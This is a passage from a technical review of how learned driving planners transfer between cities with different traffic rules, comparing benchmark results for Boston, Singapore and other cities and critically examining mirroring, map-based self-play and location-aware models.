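Only five set-ups had home errors below 1 metre in both cities. In four of them, the move to Singapore was far worse than the move to Boston, with ratios of 6.24 to 9.78 for Singapore and 0.85 to 1.28 for Boston. The fifth, a large I-JEPA network whose backbone kept learning during driver training, did worse on the move to Boston, with ratios of 6.12 for Singapore and 7.67 for Boston. When the same backbone was frozen, the ratios were 9.78 and 1.11. The cities and their rules were the same in both runs, so which move was worse depends at least partly on how the model was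 trained, or on chance, since each version was run only once.

### Four cities and very unequal data

Naeinian and colleagues also used NAVSIM, a larger benchmark with recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The planner was TransFuser, which combines cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. NAVSIM simulates a short stretch of the planned drive. The researchers call this closed-loop, but the other road users follow the recording regardless of what the car does, so the simulation leaves out most of the interaction between the car and the traffic.

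The score, called PDMS, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. A zero on either makes the whole score zero. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap from a collision, and C measures comfort. No term measures whether the car is on the correct side of the road, so a car in the wrong lane loses points only if it crashes, nearly crashes, leaves the road or makes slow progress as a result.

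With a standard supervised backbone, the scores out of 100 were:

| Trained in | Training hours | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

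The Singapore-trained planner averaged 48.9 in the other three cities, the lowest of the four planners. Naeinian and colleagues attribute this to both its small training set and left-hand driving. The results in Singapore suggest that the small training set matters a great deal. The local planner scored 41.0 there, slightly below all three planners trained on right-hand traffic. If the driving side were the main obstacle, the local planner should have had a clear advantage. The Pittsburgh planner also scored lower in its own city than the Las Vegas and Boston planners, even though all three cities drive on the right.

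Self-supervised pretraining gave mixed results. In a camera-only version of TransFuser, an MAE backbone pretrained on nuScenes raised the average score in unfamiliar cities by about 3 to 5 points, whichever city the planner was trained in. In the version with LiDAR, the same backbone lowered the Singapore-trained planner's average from 48.9 to 33.8.

### New streets in a familiar city

Scores in the training city may be too high in these comparisons. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the original version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A planner can therefore score well in its training city by remembering particular streets, an advantage it loses in any new location.

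To measure how much planners benefit from training on the streets where they are tested, the researchers divided each city into separate areas for training and testing. They compared planners trained on this new split with planners trained on the original one, which could include the same streets at other times. Both were tested on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three planners with sensors scored between 3.4 and 6.1 points lower when they had never trained on those streets. A planner with no sensors, which used only the car's own motion, scored 1.5 points lower.

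For the planner DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some planners predicted the layout of roads that were outside the view of every camera.

Models' memory of the streets they trained on also affects the nuScenes ratios. Naeinian and colleagues used 700 training scenes and 150 test scenes, the same numbers as in the standard nuScenes split. Poh and colleagues cite earlier work that found about 85% of that split overlaps geographically. When Poh and colleagues tested the SparseDrive planner on nuScenes streets separate from those it trained on, its average displacement error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. Both cities were still in the training data, so the collision rate can rise nearly tenfold without any change in the rules.

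Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the original training data. Pittsburgh drives on the right, as do Boston and Las Vegas, which remained in the training data. DiffusionDrive and another planner each lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. The planner without sensors lost 3.3 points on Pittsburgh scenes.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache also removed Pittsburgh in August 2026, but found no drop for a planner called DrivoR. Their test included computer-rendered views from positions slightly off the recorded path, while Poh and colleagues used only the original recordings. DrivoR lost 3.4 points on new streets in Poh and colleagues' test, but they leave open whether street memory matters in rendered scenes.

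### Other tests between Boston and Singapore

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, tested two other planners across the nuScenes cities. VAD-T had an error of 1.245 metres when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, and 1.157 metres in the reverse direction. SparseDrive-S had errors of 0.904 and 1.014 metres, respectively. The harder direction therefore differed between the two planners, and all four errors were far below the 5.86 metres reported by Naeinian and colleagues.

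The paper doesn't report errors for models trained and tested in the same city. On the combined test, with training data from both cities, VAD-T had an error of 0.91 metres and SparseDrive-S 0.65. By that imperfect comparison, moving to a new city raised the error by between 0.25 and 0.36 metres. The highest collision rate after a move was 0.430%, compared with 6.19% for the Swin planner. Differences in the evaluation could explain some of this gap, but models can clearly move between these two cities without a large loss in performance.

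The paper's method, also called RoCA, reduces this loss of accuracy. It stores a collection of typical paths and the scenes that go with them, then predicts a path for a new scene from the closest matches. It also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. RoCA lowered SparseDrive-S's error in Singapore from 0.904 to 0.791 metres without any Singapore data. Ordinary fine-tuning on Singapore's training data lowered it to 0.544, and fine-tuning with RoCA to 0.492. With a random 5% of that data, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the error only to 0.891, while RoCA lowered it to 0.707.

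In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison with AutoBot, a model that predicts where another vehicle will go over the next six seconds. AutoBot receives the vehicles' recent tracks and a map instead of camera images, so a city's appearance cannot affect its predictions. They also used 10,000 samples from each city to remove the imbalance in data. The model makes six guesses, and its error is the distance between the vehicle's final position and the closest guess, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the model gave that guess a low probability.

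| Trained in | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Here the asymmetry between Boston and Singapore disappears. In each city, the error of the model trained in the other is 1.3 higher than the local model's. But the results are asymmetric between Boston and Pittsburgh, even though people drive on the right in both. The Boston model's error in Pittsburgh is 1.7 higher than the local model's, while the Pittsburgh model's error in Boston is only 0.5 higher.

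Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average to left-hand traffic. In their table, the Singapore model's error in each US city is 0.8 higher than that of the model trained in the other US city, which gives a rough estimate of how much left-hand traffic could matter. Other differences between Singapore and the United States must account for some of that gap, so if the effects are additive, 0.8 is probably closer to an upper limit than a best guess. The estimate may not apply to planners that use cameras, because AutoBot's map includes the direction of each lane.

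*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) used the same four cities as NAVSIM. It fine-tuned an existing planner on three cities and tested it on the fourth, holding out each city in turn, with three training runs for each combination. Scores in the held-out city were between 80% and 99% of those in the training cities. When Singapore was held out, the fine-tuning data contained no left-hand traffic. The test was open-loop and used only 50 scenes per city.

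### What open-loop error misses

Planners can get a low open-loop error with very little information about the road. AD-MLP is a small network that uses the car's recent motion and no camera images. In tests by Yasarla and colleagues, its average error was 0.66 metres, the same as that of PARA-Drive, a full camera-based planner. Most driving is a smooth continuation of the last few seconds, so extending the car's motion works well on average. But on 689 samples in which the car had to turn, AD-MLP's collision rate was 1.40%, compared with 0.24% for PARA-Drive.

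Testing a planner on recorded drives could hide a changed convention. In a recording from Singapore, the car is already on the left when the test begins, because a human drove it there. A planner that would drive on the right after a turn can still score well on a straight road by continuing in its lane.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, found that learned planners did best in open-loop tests but struggled in closed-loop tests, where a simple rule-based planner scored highest. The comparison somewhat favoured that planner because the simulated traffic followed similar rules.

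### Closed-loop tests in Germany and San Francisco

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nuPlan planners in closed loop in cities outside their training data. The planners had been trained on, or developed for, the US cities and Singapore. The test has 1,182 scenarios based on drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The planners receive the positions of road users and a map, so again the appearance of the streets doesn't affect the results.

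The scores below are out of 100, with the surrounding traffic replayed from the recordings. The human row shows the recorded driver's own score.

| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | All new cities | Munich | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 77.8 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
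| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 59.5 |
| CaRL | Trial and error with rewards | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 86.5 |
| Human | | 96.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 94.0 |

Traffic keeps to the right in all five new cities, as it does in three of the four familiar ones. Even so, PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner lost more than half their score in San Francisco, another US city.

The planners rarely drove against traffic, scoring between 97% and 99.5% for driving in the correct direction, although Canevaro and colleagues had loosened that measure. They had more trouble moving along the route. PlanTF made only 36% of the human driver's progress and PDM-Closed 50%, while CaRL made 83%. The new scenarios have many more pedestrians and cyclists than the familiar ones, and several planners got stuck or stopped when they should have kept moving.

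Canevaro and colleagues also allowed larger departures from the road and smaller safety gaps than nuPlan normally does. Under the usual limits, the human drivers' score would have dropped from about 90 to 65, mostly because of manoeuvres that were safe. A benchmark's scoring can thus reflect local assumptions about good driving, and a planner tested in a new city may lose points for breaking them.

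A planner's score also depends on how the other simulated cars behave. PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when those cars reacted to it instead of following the recording. The planner and the roads were the same, so a transfer gap measured in one kind of simulated traffic may not hold in another.

Canevaro and colleagues leave the separate effects of road layout, crowding and regional driving norms to future work. A test on a mirrored map could isolate the effect of driving on the left or the right.

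In a separate test, the researchers added random errors to the planners' steering and acceleration that persisted for about half a second. At the strongest setting, PlanTF's score in the familiar cities fell from 84.3 to 42.7, while CaRL's fell only from 93.9 to 87.1. In one example, the Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. Because the disturbance caused this, driving on the wrong side of the road does not by itself show that a planner is following the convention of the place where it trained.

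## Experiments that mirror the road or retrain on the local map

A mirror image of a Boston street has traffic on the left, but the same lane widths, junctions and crowding as the original. Mirroring a road therefore comes close to changing the driving side alone, which no comparison between two real cities can do. One group of researchers mirrored camera images and another mirrored maps. The second group also retrained a driving policy on the new city's map to find out how much it could learn without recordings of local drivers.

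### Mirrored camera images on Australian highways

*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) adapts a steering network from US roads to highways in Queensland, Australia, where traffic keeps left. The network, PilotNet, predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The US images came from an NVIDIA dataset. For the Australian images, the researchers picked 30,000 frames with varied steering from about five hours of highway driving, so that long straight stretches would not dominate.

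They trained PilotNet on either the US images or mirrored US images, with and without then fine-tuning it on the Australian frames. They repeated the experiment with ResNet, a deeper network. The error in the table below is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded steering angles on Australian highways.

The last three columns give "attention shares", which estimate, in per cent, how much the road to the left of the car's lane, the lane itself and the road to the right each contributed to the prediction. Mehraban and colleagues calculated them with integrated gradients, a method that measures how much each pixel affects the output as the image fades in from blank.

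| Network | Training | Error | Left | Lane | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | US | 343.59 | 25.3 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| PilotNet | Mirrored US | 930.03 | 75.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 |
| PilotNet | US, then Australian | 4.17 | 41.2 | 48.5 | 10.3 |
| PilotNet | Mirrored US, then Australian | 3.51 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 19.2 |
| ResNet | US | 359.57 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 51.8 |
| ResNet | Mirrored US | 824.27 | 64.9 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
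| ResNet | US, then Australian | 4.18 | 44.0 | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| ResNet | Mirrored US, then Australian | 3.88 | 52.2 | 27.9 | 19.9 |

PilotNet and ResNet both had the highest error when trained only on mirrored US images, and the lowest when they were then fine-tuned. Training first on mirrored rather than ordinary US images cut the error after fine-tuning by 15.8% for PilotNet and 7.2% for ResNet.

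Mehraban and colleagues attribute the bad result to reversed road signs and lettering in the mirrored images, which taught the network false associations and made its predictions "random". By their account, the network had also been trained on left-hand lanes early, so fine-tuning could correct the false associations and keep the useful part. But backwards lettering seems too small a cause for an error almost three times as large. The network receives images of only 200 by 66 pixels, in which most signs would be illegible even unmirrored.

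Attention to the left side is not good evidence that a network has learned to drive on the left, because PilotNet steered worst when 75% of its attention was there. The researchers do count a shift of attention to the left among the signs of adaptation, as long as it does not go too far.

### A mirrored drive needs mirrored steering

Mirroring a recorded drive correctly means flipping every picture and reversing the sign of every steering angle. If the road bends left and the driver steers 10 degrees left, the mirrored road bends right and the correct steering angle is 10 degrees right. A network trained on flipped pictures with the original angles will learn to steer away from each bend.

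Mehraban and colleagues describe flipping the images horizontally but never mention reversing the steering angles. They may have reversed them without reporting it, but their results give some reason to doubt that. After training on mirrored images alone, the correlation between predicted and recorded angles was −0.47 for PilotNet and −0.55 for ResNet. Random predictions would have a correlation near zero, while a network that turns the wrong way at bends would have a negative one. If the predictions only had the wrong sign, correcting it would give correlations of 0.47 and 0.55, about as good as the best fine-tuned networks, at 0.44 and 0.55.

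This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper also describes the PilotNet figures as the slopes of lines fitted to the predicted and recorded angles. A slope and a correlation are equal only if the two sets of angles vary by the same amount, but the mirrored network's predictions swung between about −60 and +80 degrees on highways that needed only gentle steering. If −0.47 is a slope, the correlation is close to zero and "random" is a fair description. Until someone repeats the experiment with reversed angles, the error of 930.03 is little evidence of whether mirroring works.

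The large drop in error after fine-tuning is also hard to attribute to the driving side. Fine-tuned PilotNet had an error of only 4.17 even though its predictions tracked the recorded angles poorly, which is possible only if those angles vary little. A program that always output the average Australian angle would have an error of at most about 7, calculated from the published figures. So most of the improvement from 343.59 could have come from learning that highway steering is gentle. The car and camera also differed between the two datasets, and the experiment did not include a move between two places where people drive on the right.

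The comparison between the two fine-tuned versions of each network is more informative, since they differ only in whether the US images were mirrored. Mirroring helped both networks a little. But the paper gives one result for each version, without repeated runs, and the test is open-loop on highways, so it includes no junctions and no oncoming cars that react.

### Retraining on the map of the new city

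Wang and colleagues worked with maps and vehicle positions instead of images, so the appearance of a city could not affect their policies. Their method, NOMAD, assumes that a developer can get a detailed lane map of a new city, along with its speed limits and typical traffic density, much more cheaply than recordings of its drivers.

They took 4,000 nine-second scenarios per city from nuPlan, using 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. NOMAD then has three steps:

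1. Behaviour cloning on recordings from the source city produces an original policy, π⁰.
2. A program places cars on the lanes of the target city's map, facing the way the traffic runs, and gives each one a goal further along the route. It makes eight scenes for each piece of map, or 25,600 in all.
3. A copy of the original policy drives all the cars in these scenes and keeps learning by self-play.

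The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. It has no term for driving on the correct side. But a car must get within 2 metres of its goal, which lies close to the centre of a lane that runs in the car's direction. In Singapore that lane is on the left, so a car that stays on the right will usually miss its goal. The cars can therefore learn to keep left from the map, without encountering any Singaporean drivers.

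With this reward alone, the policy might find strange ways of reaching its goals. NOMAD therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and the full problem is to

maximise J_PPO(θ) − λ · E[(1/H) Σ D_KL(π⁰(·|oₜ) ‖ π_θ(·|oₜ))]

J_PPO is the objective of a standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, which makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected and limits how far the policy can change in one update. π_θ is the new policy, oₜ is what a car observes at step t, H is the number of steps and λ is the weight of the penalty, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.08. The divergence D_KL compares the two policies' probabilities for each action a:

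D_KL = Σ π⁰(a|o) log[π⁰(a|o) / π_θ(a|o)], summed over the actions a

Suppose the Boston policy moves right on a narrow street with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. If the new policy reverses those probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. If it moves right only 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.82, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training can thus remove a habit that lowers the reward enough, but it tends to leave the rest of the policy's driving unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that a larger λ made the driving more humanlike, but fewer cars reached their goals.

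Training took 1 billion steps of simulated driving and 72 hours of computing on NVIDIA A100 chips. The table shows the results in Singapore. Success is the share of cars that reach their goal in time. Realism measures how well the cars' speeds, distances and positions on the road match those of the human drivers in the recordings.

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.45% | 0.615 |
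| Cloned from Boston drivers | 42.25% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 55.49% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, from Boston to Singapore | 87.28–94.27% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Human drivers' recorded moves | 88.26% | 0.806 |

The range for NOMAD covers versions saved at different points in training. Its success rates in the high eighties and nineties do not mean that it drives as well as people. The human drivers score only 88.26% because the simulator rounds their movements to a fixed set of allowed steps, and the rounding errors add up. A collision also does not end a run, so a car that hits another vehicle still counts as a success if it reaches its goal.

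### Where the gain comes from

The Boston policy scored 55.77% in Boston and about 13.5 points lower in Singapore. NOMAD then raised the Singapore score by 45 to 52 points, so most of the gain goes beyond closing the transfer gap. The cloned policy was weak even in Boston, after training on only 3,200 short scenarios, and a billion steps of practice would probably have improved it there too.

Self-play helps less when it takes place in the wrong city. Wang and colleagues trained the Boston policy with the same kind of self-play on Boston's streets, then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the cloned policy, but its success rate levelled off well below NOMAD's. Adding human recordings from Singapore to the training improved only modestly on NOMAD.

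Practising in Singapore may help NOMAD partly by making it familiar with particular streets. All the Singapore scenarios come from one district, and the training and test scenarios share its road network. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic, since a developer would have the city's map before launch. But the shared roads give NOMAD an advantage that the Boston policies did not have, and Poh and colleagues measured the same kind of advantage in other planners.

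The researchers also trained a policy in Singapore from scratch, without the cloned starting point or the penalty. It reached about 99% success, so it could learn which lanes to use from the map and the goals alone, but its realism stayed between about 0.65 and 0.70. The human recordings from Boston seem to have contributed a driving style that carried over to Singapore.

### Mirroring Singapore and Boston

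To find out how much of the loss came from the driving side, Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore scenarios so that traffic kept to the right. They kept the direction of each lane line but reversed the direction of each road edge, presumably so that the road stayed on the expected side of the edge. They then tested the unchanged Boston policy on the mirrored Singapore scenarios, and the Singapore policy on mirrored Boston scenarios.

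| Policy cloned from | Tested in | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 55.77% | 0.702 |
| Boston | Singapore | 42.25% | 0.680 |
| Boston | Mirrored Singapore | 43.96% | 0.676 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 55.49% | 0.701 |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.67% | 0.659 |
| Singapore | Mirrored Boston | 38.20% | 0.628 |

Mirroring raised the Boston policy's success in Singapore by 1.71 points, about an eighth of the 13.52-point gap. It raised the Singapore policy's success in Boston by 1.53 points, about a twelfth of the 18.82-point gap. Both policies still did much worse in the mirrored city than at home, even though traffic there now kept to the side they had learned. Wang and colleagues conclude that driving side alone cannot explain the loss, and point to road geometry, junction layout, lane widths and traffic density.

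This is much better evidence than a comparison of error ratios between cities, because the two tests in each pair differ only in whether the map is mirrored. There are still several reasons not to treat an eighth as the general effect of changing the side of the road.

First, the differences are small enough for chance to matter. With 800 scenarios, a success rate of 42% has a standard error of about 1.7 points if each scenario counts as one trial, or about 1 point if each contains three independent cars. The original and mirrored tests use the same streets, which should reduce the noise in the difference, but the true effect could still be nearly zero or twice the measured one. Both directions gave similar gains, which is somewhat reassuring.

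Second, other failures can hide the effect of the driving side. Suppose a car would leave the road because Singapore's lanes are too narrow for the way it was trained to drive. It fails on both the original and the mirrored map, so correcting the driving side doesn't improve its performance. If the developer first trained the policy to handle narrow lanes, correcting the side might recover more of the lost performance.

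Third, the Singapore policy's realism in Boston fell from 0.659 to 0.628 with mirroring. This is odd, because removing a difference between the cities should make the cars drive more like local people. The mirrored maps may contain a flaw that impaired the policies' driving. A realism score for the human drivers on the same maps would have helped test this, but the comparison does not include one.

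A test on cities that share a driving side supports the same conclusion as the mirroring. Wang and colleagues used NOMAD to adapt a Boston policy to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, and report gains comparable to those from Boston to Singapore. A policy can therefore benefit greatly from practice on the local map even when it has no new driving side to learn. This fits the results of Feng and colleagues, whose prediction model also lost accuracy when moved from Boston to Pittsburgh.

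### How the moved cars failed

Wang and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. The figures below are percentages of all runs, and the last column covers runs in which the car neither crashed nor left the road but ran out of time before reaching its goal.

| Move | Policy | All failures | Left the road | Collided | Both | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | Cloned | 57.7 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 20.5 |
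| Boston to Singapore | NOMAD | 7.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Singapore to Boston | Cloned | 63.3 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 33.3 |
| Singapore to Boston | NOMAD | 13.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 9.7 |

The Boston policy's main problem in Singapore was leaving the road, which happened in 36.0% of runs. In one of the paper's examples, two cars drift off a narrow Singapore street within 2.4 seconds. Only 3.9% of runs were failures involving a collision, compared with 11.2% for the Singapore policy in Boston.

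The collision figures are a poor measure of wrong-side driving. One of the collisions in Boston is a rear-end crash, in which a car travelling at about 10 metres per second hits one travelling at 6. In the same scene, another car enters a junction without giving way. A car can also drive smoothly down the wrong side of an empty street, pass its goal one lane over and be counted in the last column. Wrong-side driving may also take a car over the edge of the road.

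The breakdown covers only the moved policies. Since the cloned policies also failed about 44% of the time at home, many of these failures would probably have happened without any move.

### When every car has the same habit

The same policy drives every moving car in these tests, so a habit of driving on the wrong side may cause little conflict because all the cars share it. The mirrored-map test may therefore underestimate the problems that habit would cause among local drivers.

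The test scenes give this worry some support. Traffic is light, with a median of three vehicles in each Singapore scene, about half of them stationary at the start. A car on the wrong side will often meet no other vehicle, so the habit may cause few problems even before considering shared conventions.

However, the goals limit how much the cars can gain from sharing a habit. Each car starts where a human driver was and must reach a point on that driver's path, normally on the local side of the road. A car that stays on the other side will usually fail, even if the road is empty.

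Cars that share a habit can still crash. In one Singapore scene, two Boston-trained cars approach each other. Each drifts to its right, towards the opposing lane, and they collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. They would have passed safely if both had finished changing sides earlier, or if neither had started.

The Singapore policy's head-on crash in Boston happens 3.6 seconds into a scene with four cars. By 6.1 seconds, the car that drifted into the oncoming lane and a third car that also drifted left have gone off the road. Three of the four cars collide during the run, and none reaches its goal. With NOMAD, all four keep right through the same curve and reach their goals. These examples show cloned policies keeping to the source city's side of the road, but Wang and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the scenes don't show how often this happens.

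To test this worry more directly, the researchers let the policy drive one car while all the others repeated what human drivers had done in the recordings. Success was lower and realism was higher than when one policy drove every car. NOMAD still beat the cloned policy by a large margin in Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, so its advantage does not depend on sharing the road with copies of itself.

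The lower success would be expected if a shared habit had been protecting the cars, but Wang and colleagues favour another possible cause. In self-play, a car learns to merge and give way among others that respond to it. A replayed car doesn't respond, and will drive straight into a gap that another car has just taken. This would lower success even if every car kept to the correct side.

Testing the Boston policy with replayed traffic on both the original and the mirrored Singapore map could separate these explanations. The replayed cars would be equally unresponsive on both maps, so only the driving side would differ. If the shared habit had hidden much of the driving side's effect, mirroring would recover clearly more than 1.7 points in this test. Wang and colleagues report no such test. Until someone runs it, an eighth is an estimate for one weak policy in light traffic among its own copies,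 and it is probably too low for a car among local drivers.

*TerraZero* provides some evidence that a policy trained with a penalty for driving against the lane direction can keep to the local side among human traffic. A policy cloned from Boston drivers has no such penalty in its training. In the paper's safety test, the policy drives one car while all the others replay their recordings. The score is the lowest of four measures, including driving in the correct direction, so good results on the other three cannot hide wrong-way driving. Scores depended on the city where the policy was tested, not on where it had trained, but each score averages only about 100 scenarios.

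Wang and colleagues also checked whether NOMAD's cars had settled on private conventions, such as an arbitrary rule about who goes first, that would fail with unfamiliar partners. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds, then paired policies from different runs, a test called cross-play. For every saved version they tested, average success with a partner from another run was within half a point of success with a copy of itself. This is good evidence that the runs agree with one another, though some agreement is unsurprising because all five stayed close to a policy cloned from human drivers in the source city and practised on the same map. The test does not show that the policies would agree with drivers in Singapore.

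### Local custom that the map leaves out

Wang and colleagues list among NOMAD's limits that local driving culture and social conventions are hard to capture from map structure alone. A policy can learn from a lane map which way the traffic runs, but not how patient people are at a junction. The researchers describe NOMAD as a way to adapt a policy with few resources and do not claim that the result is ready for real streets.

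Their own measurements fit this caution. As NOMAD trained in Singapore, the part of its realism score for staying on the road rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87. The part for distances and collisions with other road users barely changed, and the part for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The policy had learned the shape of Singapore's roads, but on these measures it had not come closer to how people there drive around one another.

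The practice scenes gave it little opportunity to do so. The nearest vehicle was typically 124 metres away in the generated scenes, compared with 27 metres in the recorded Singapore scenes used for the test. All the other cars during practice were also driven by a policy that had started from Boston's customs. If Singaporean drivers leave smaller gaps or give way in a different order, the simulator would not have shown it.

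The realism score reflects such customs only when they affect how vehicles move. It does not directly measure horns, signals or courtesy gestures. A driver who waves another car through appears in the data only as a vehicle that slows down.

The maps lacked even some written rules. They had no posted speed limits, so Wang and colleagues instead used the highest starting speed among the recorded vehicles in each area. The maps also did not mark where people may park at the kerb, and the generator could not put parked cars in realistic places. In one test scene with a long row of parked cars, the NOMAD car drove so cautiously that it did not reach its goal in time.

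## Experiments that tell the model which rules apply

A lane map shows the direction of traffic, but a driving model trained on one, as NOMAD's was, never learns whether it may turn right at a red light. A developer can supply such rules by adding the car's location to the model's input, or by giving a language model the text of the local traffic law. A model might also infer the local convention from how other road users behave.

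### Adding the location to the input

Zhu and colleagues call their location-aware driving model AnyD. It receives the location as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the city, and it predicts five points on the car's path over the next 2.5 seconds.

An image network first turns the picture into 512 feature maps, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. AnyD also learns 512 numbers for each city, called the city's embedding. An attention module combines the embedding with the image features and gives each feature map a weight. Three versions of this calculation, called heads, run side by side, and the model adds up their results:

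F_g = Σ α_h z_h ⊗ F, summed over the heads h

F stands for the original feature maps and z_h for the weights from head h. α_h sets how much that head counts, and ⊗ multiplies each feature map by its weight. All the cities therefore share one network that can amplify a feature in Singapore and suppress it in Boston.

The training loss adds two "contrastive" terms to ordinary behaviour cloning:

L = L_BC + λ_c L_cmd + λ_g L_geo

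L_cmd deals with the shortage of turns in the data, which contain about 20 examples of driving forward for every 2 left turns and 3 right turns. AnyD has a separate output branch for each navigation command. For a recorded right turn, L_cmd compares the distance d_c between each branch's path and the human's path:

L_cmd = −log [exp(−d_right/τ) / Σ exp(−d_c/τ)], summed over the commands c

Suppose there are three branches and the constant τ is 1. If the right-turn branch is 0.5 metres off and the other two are 3 metres off, the loss is 0.15. If all three are 0.5 metres off, the loss is 1.10, because the model does not distinguish between the commands. L_geo applies the same idea to the head weights α, so that scenes from one city get similar weights and scenes from different cities get different ones.

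Zhu and colleagues trained AnyD on about 245,000 samples from three public datasets, Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Waymo, which cover ten US cities and Singapore. The table gives the average displacement error in metres. TCP is a planner from earlier research.

| Planner | All 11 cities | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, no location | 1.22 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| AnyD's own planner, no location | 1.16 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
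| AnyD | 1.05 | 0.82 | 1.03 |

AnyD's error is 9.5% lower than that of the same planner without location. The gain of over 14% claimed in the paper's abstract is relative to earlier planners. Simply attaching the city to the image features reduced the error only from 1.16 to 1.14. The attention module brought it down to 1.09, and the contrastive terms to 1.05.

Singapore, the only one of the 11 cities that drives on the left, gained about 6% from the location, less than the average, and TCP did slightly better there without it. This suggests that the location's main benefit was not in showing which side to drive on. A camera-based planner may well recognise Singapore from the picture, and the recorded car is already on the left when each test begins. The gain was larger, from 0.95 to 0.82, when each city kept its own recordings and shared only updates to the model.

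Much of what AnyD learns from location seems to concern road types and their speeds. Its largest gain was on highways, where the error fell from 7.66 to 1.37 metres. In a separate experiment, dividing Miami into three areas, including the beach and downtown, lowered the error there from 1.60 to 1.11, although traffic law is presumably much the same in all three.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the network the same image twice, first with Boston's embedding and then with Singapore's. Its attention moved from the middle and right of the image to the left. This is good evidence that the location alone can change which part of the road the network uses. They don't report whether the planned path also changed sides.

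Zhu and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, a driving simulator, after changing one of its towns to left-hand traffic and adding aggressive drivers and jaywalkers to another. The driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, was 0.50 for AnyD and 0.36 for an earlier planner. The two planners also differ in design, which accounted for 0.08 metres of AnyD's 0.19-metre advantage in the open-loop test, so the location probably does not explain all of AnyD's advantage in CARLA either. They describe the overall success rates as quite low.

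AnyD cannot handle a region without data, because a city outside the training set has no embedding and a new one would start as arbitrary numbers. A developer could enter Singapore's code in London to make the car keep left, but the car would also follow Singapore's other driving habits. To add Guangzhou in China, Zhu and colleagues had to fine-tune AnyD on recordings from that city. Afterwards, its error there was 0.84 metres, and its average error in the original 11 cities barely changed.

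Cheaper data improved AnyD's predictions in cities already in its training data. The researchers added ten hours of YouTube driving videos and used AnyD to fill in the missing paths, which reduced its average error to 0.97. In a country with different rules, this method could fill in paths that follow the old rules.

### Giving a language model the driver's handbook

A driver's handbook is much easier to get than recordings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, describe LLaDA, a system that uses the handbook to amend a driving plan without any further training. It works as follows:

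1. A driver or a planning program supplies a plan, such as "turn right". A person or a vision-language model describes the scene and anything unexpected, such as a honk from another car.
2. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, and a program finds the paragraphs of the local handbook that contain them.
3. GPT-4 receives those paragraphs with the original plan and writes a new one.
4. In a self-driving car, a planner then turns the new instructions into a path.

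For example, a driver from San Francisco plans to turn right on red in New York City. LLaDA's new plan is not to turn unless a sign permits it.

Li and colleagues asked 24 people to judge LLaDA's instructions in eight cases, with the relevant local law in front of them. In 70.3% of the answers, people thought the instructions strictly followed the law, and in 82.8% they found the instructions very or extremely helpful. So some people must have found an instruction helpful without being sure it was legal.

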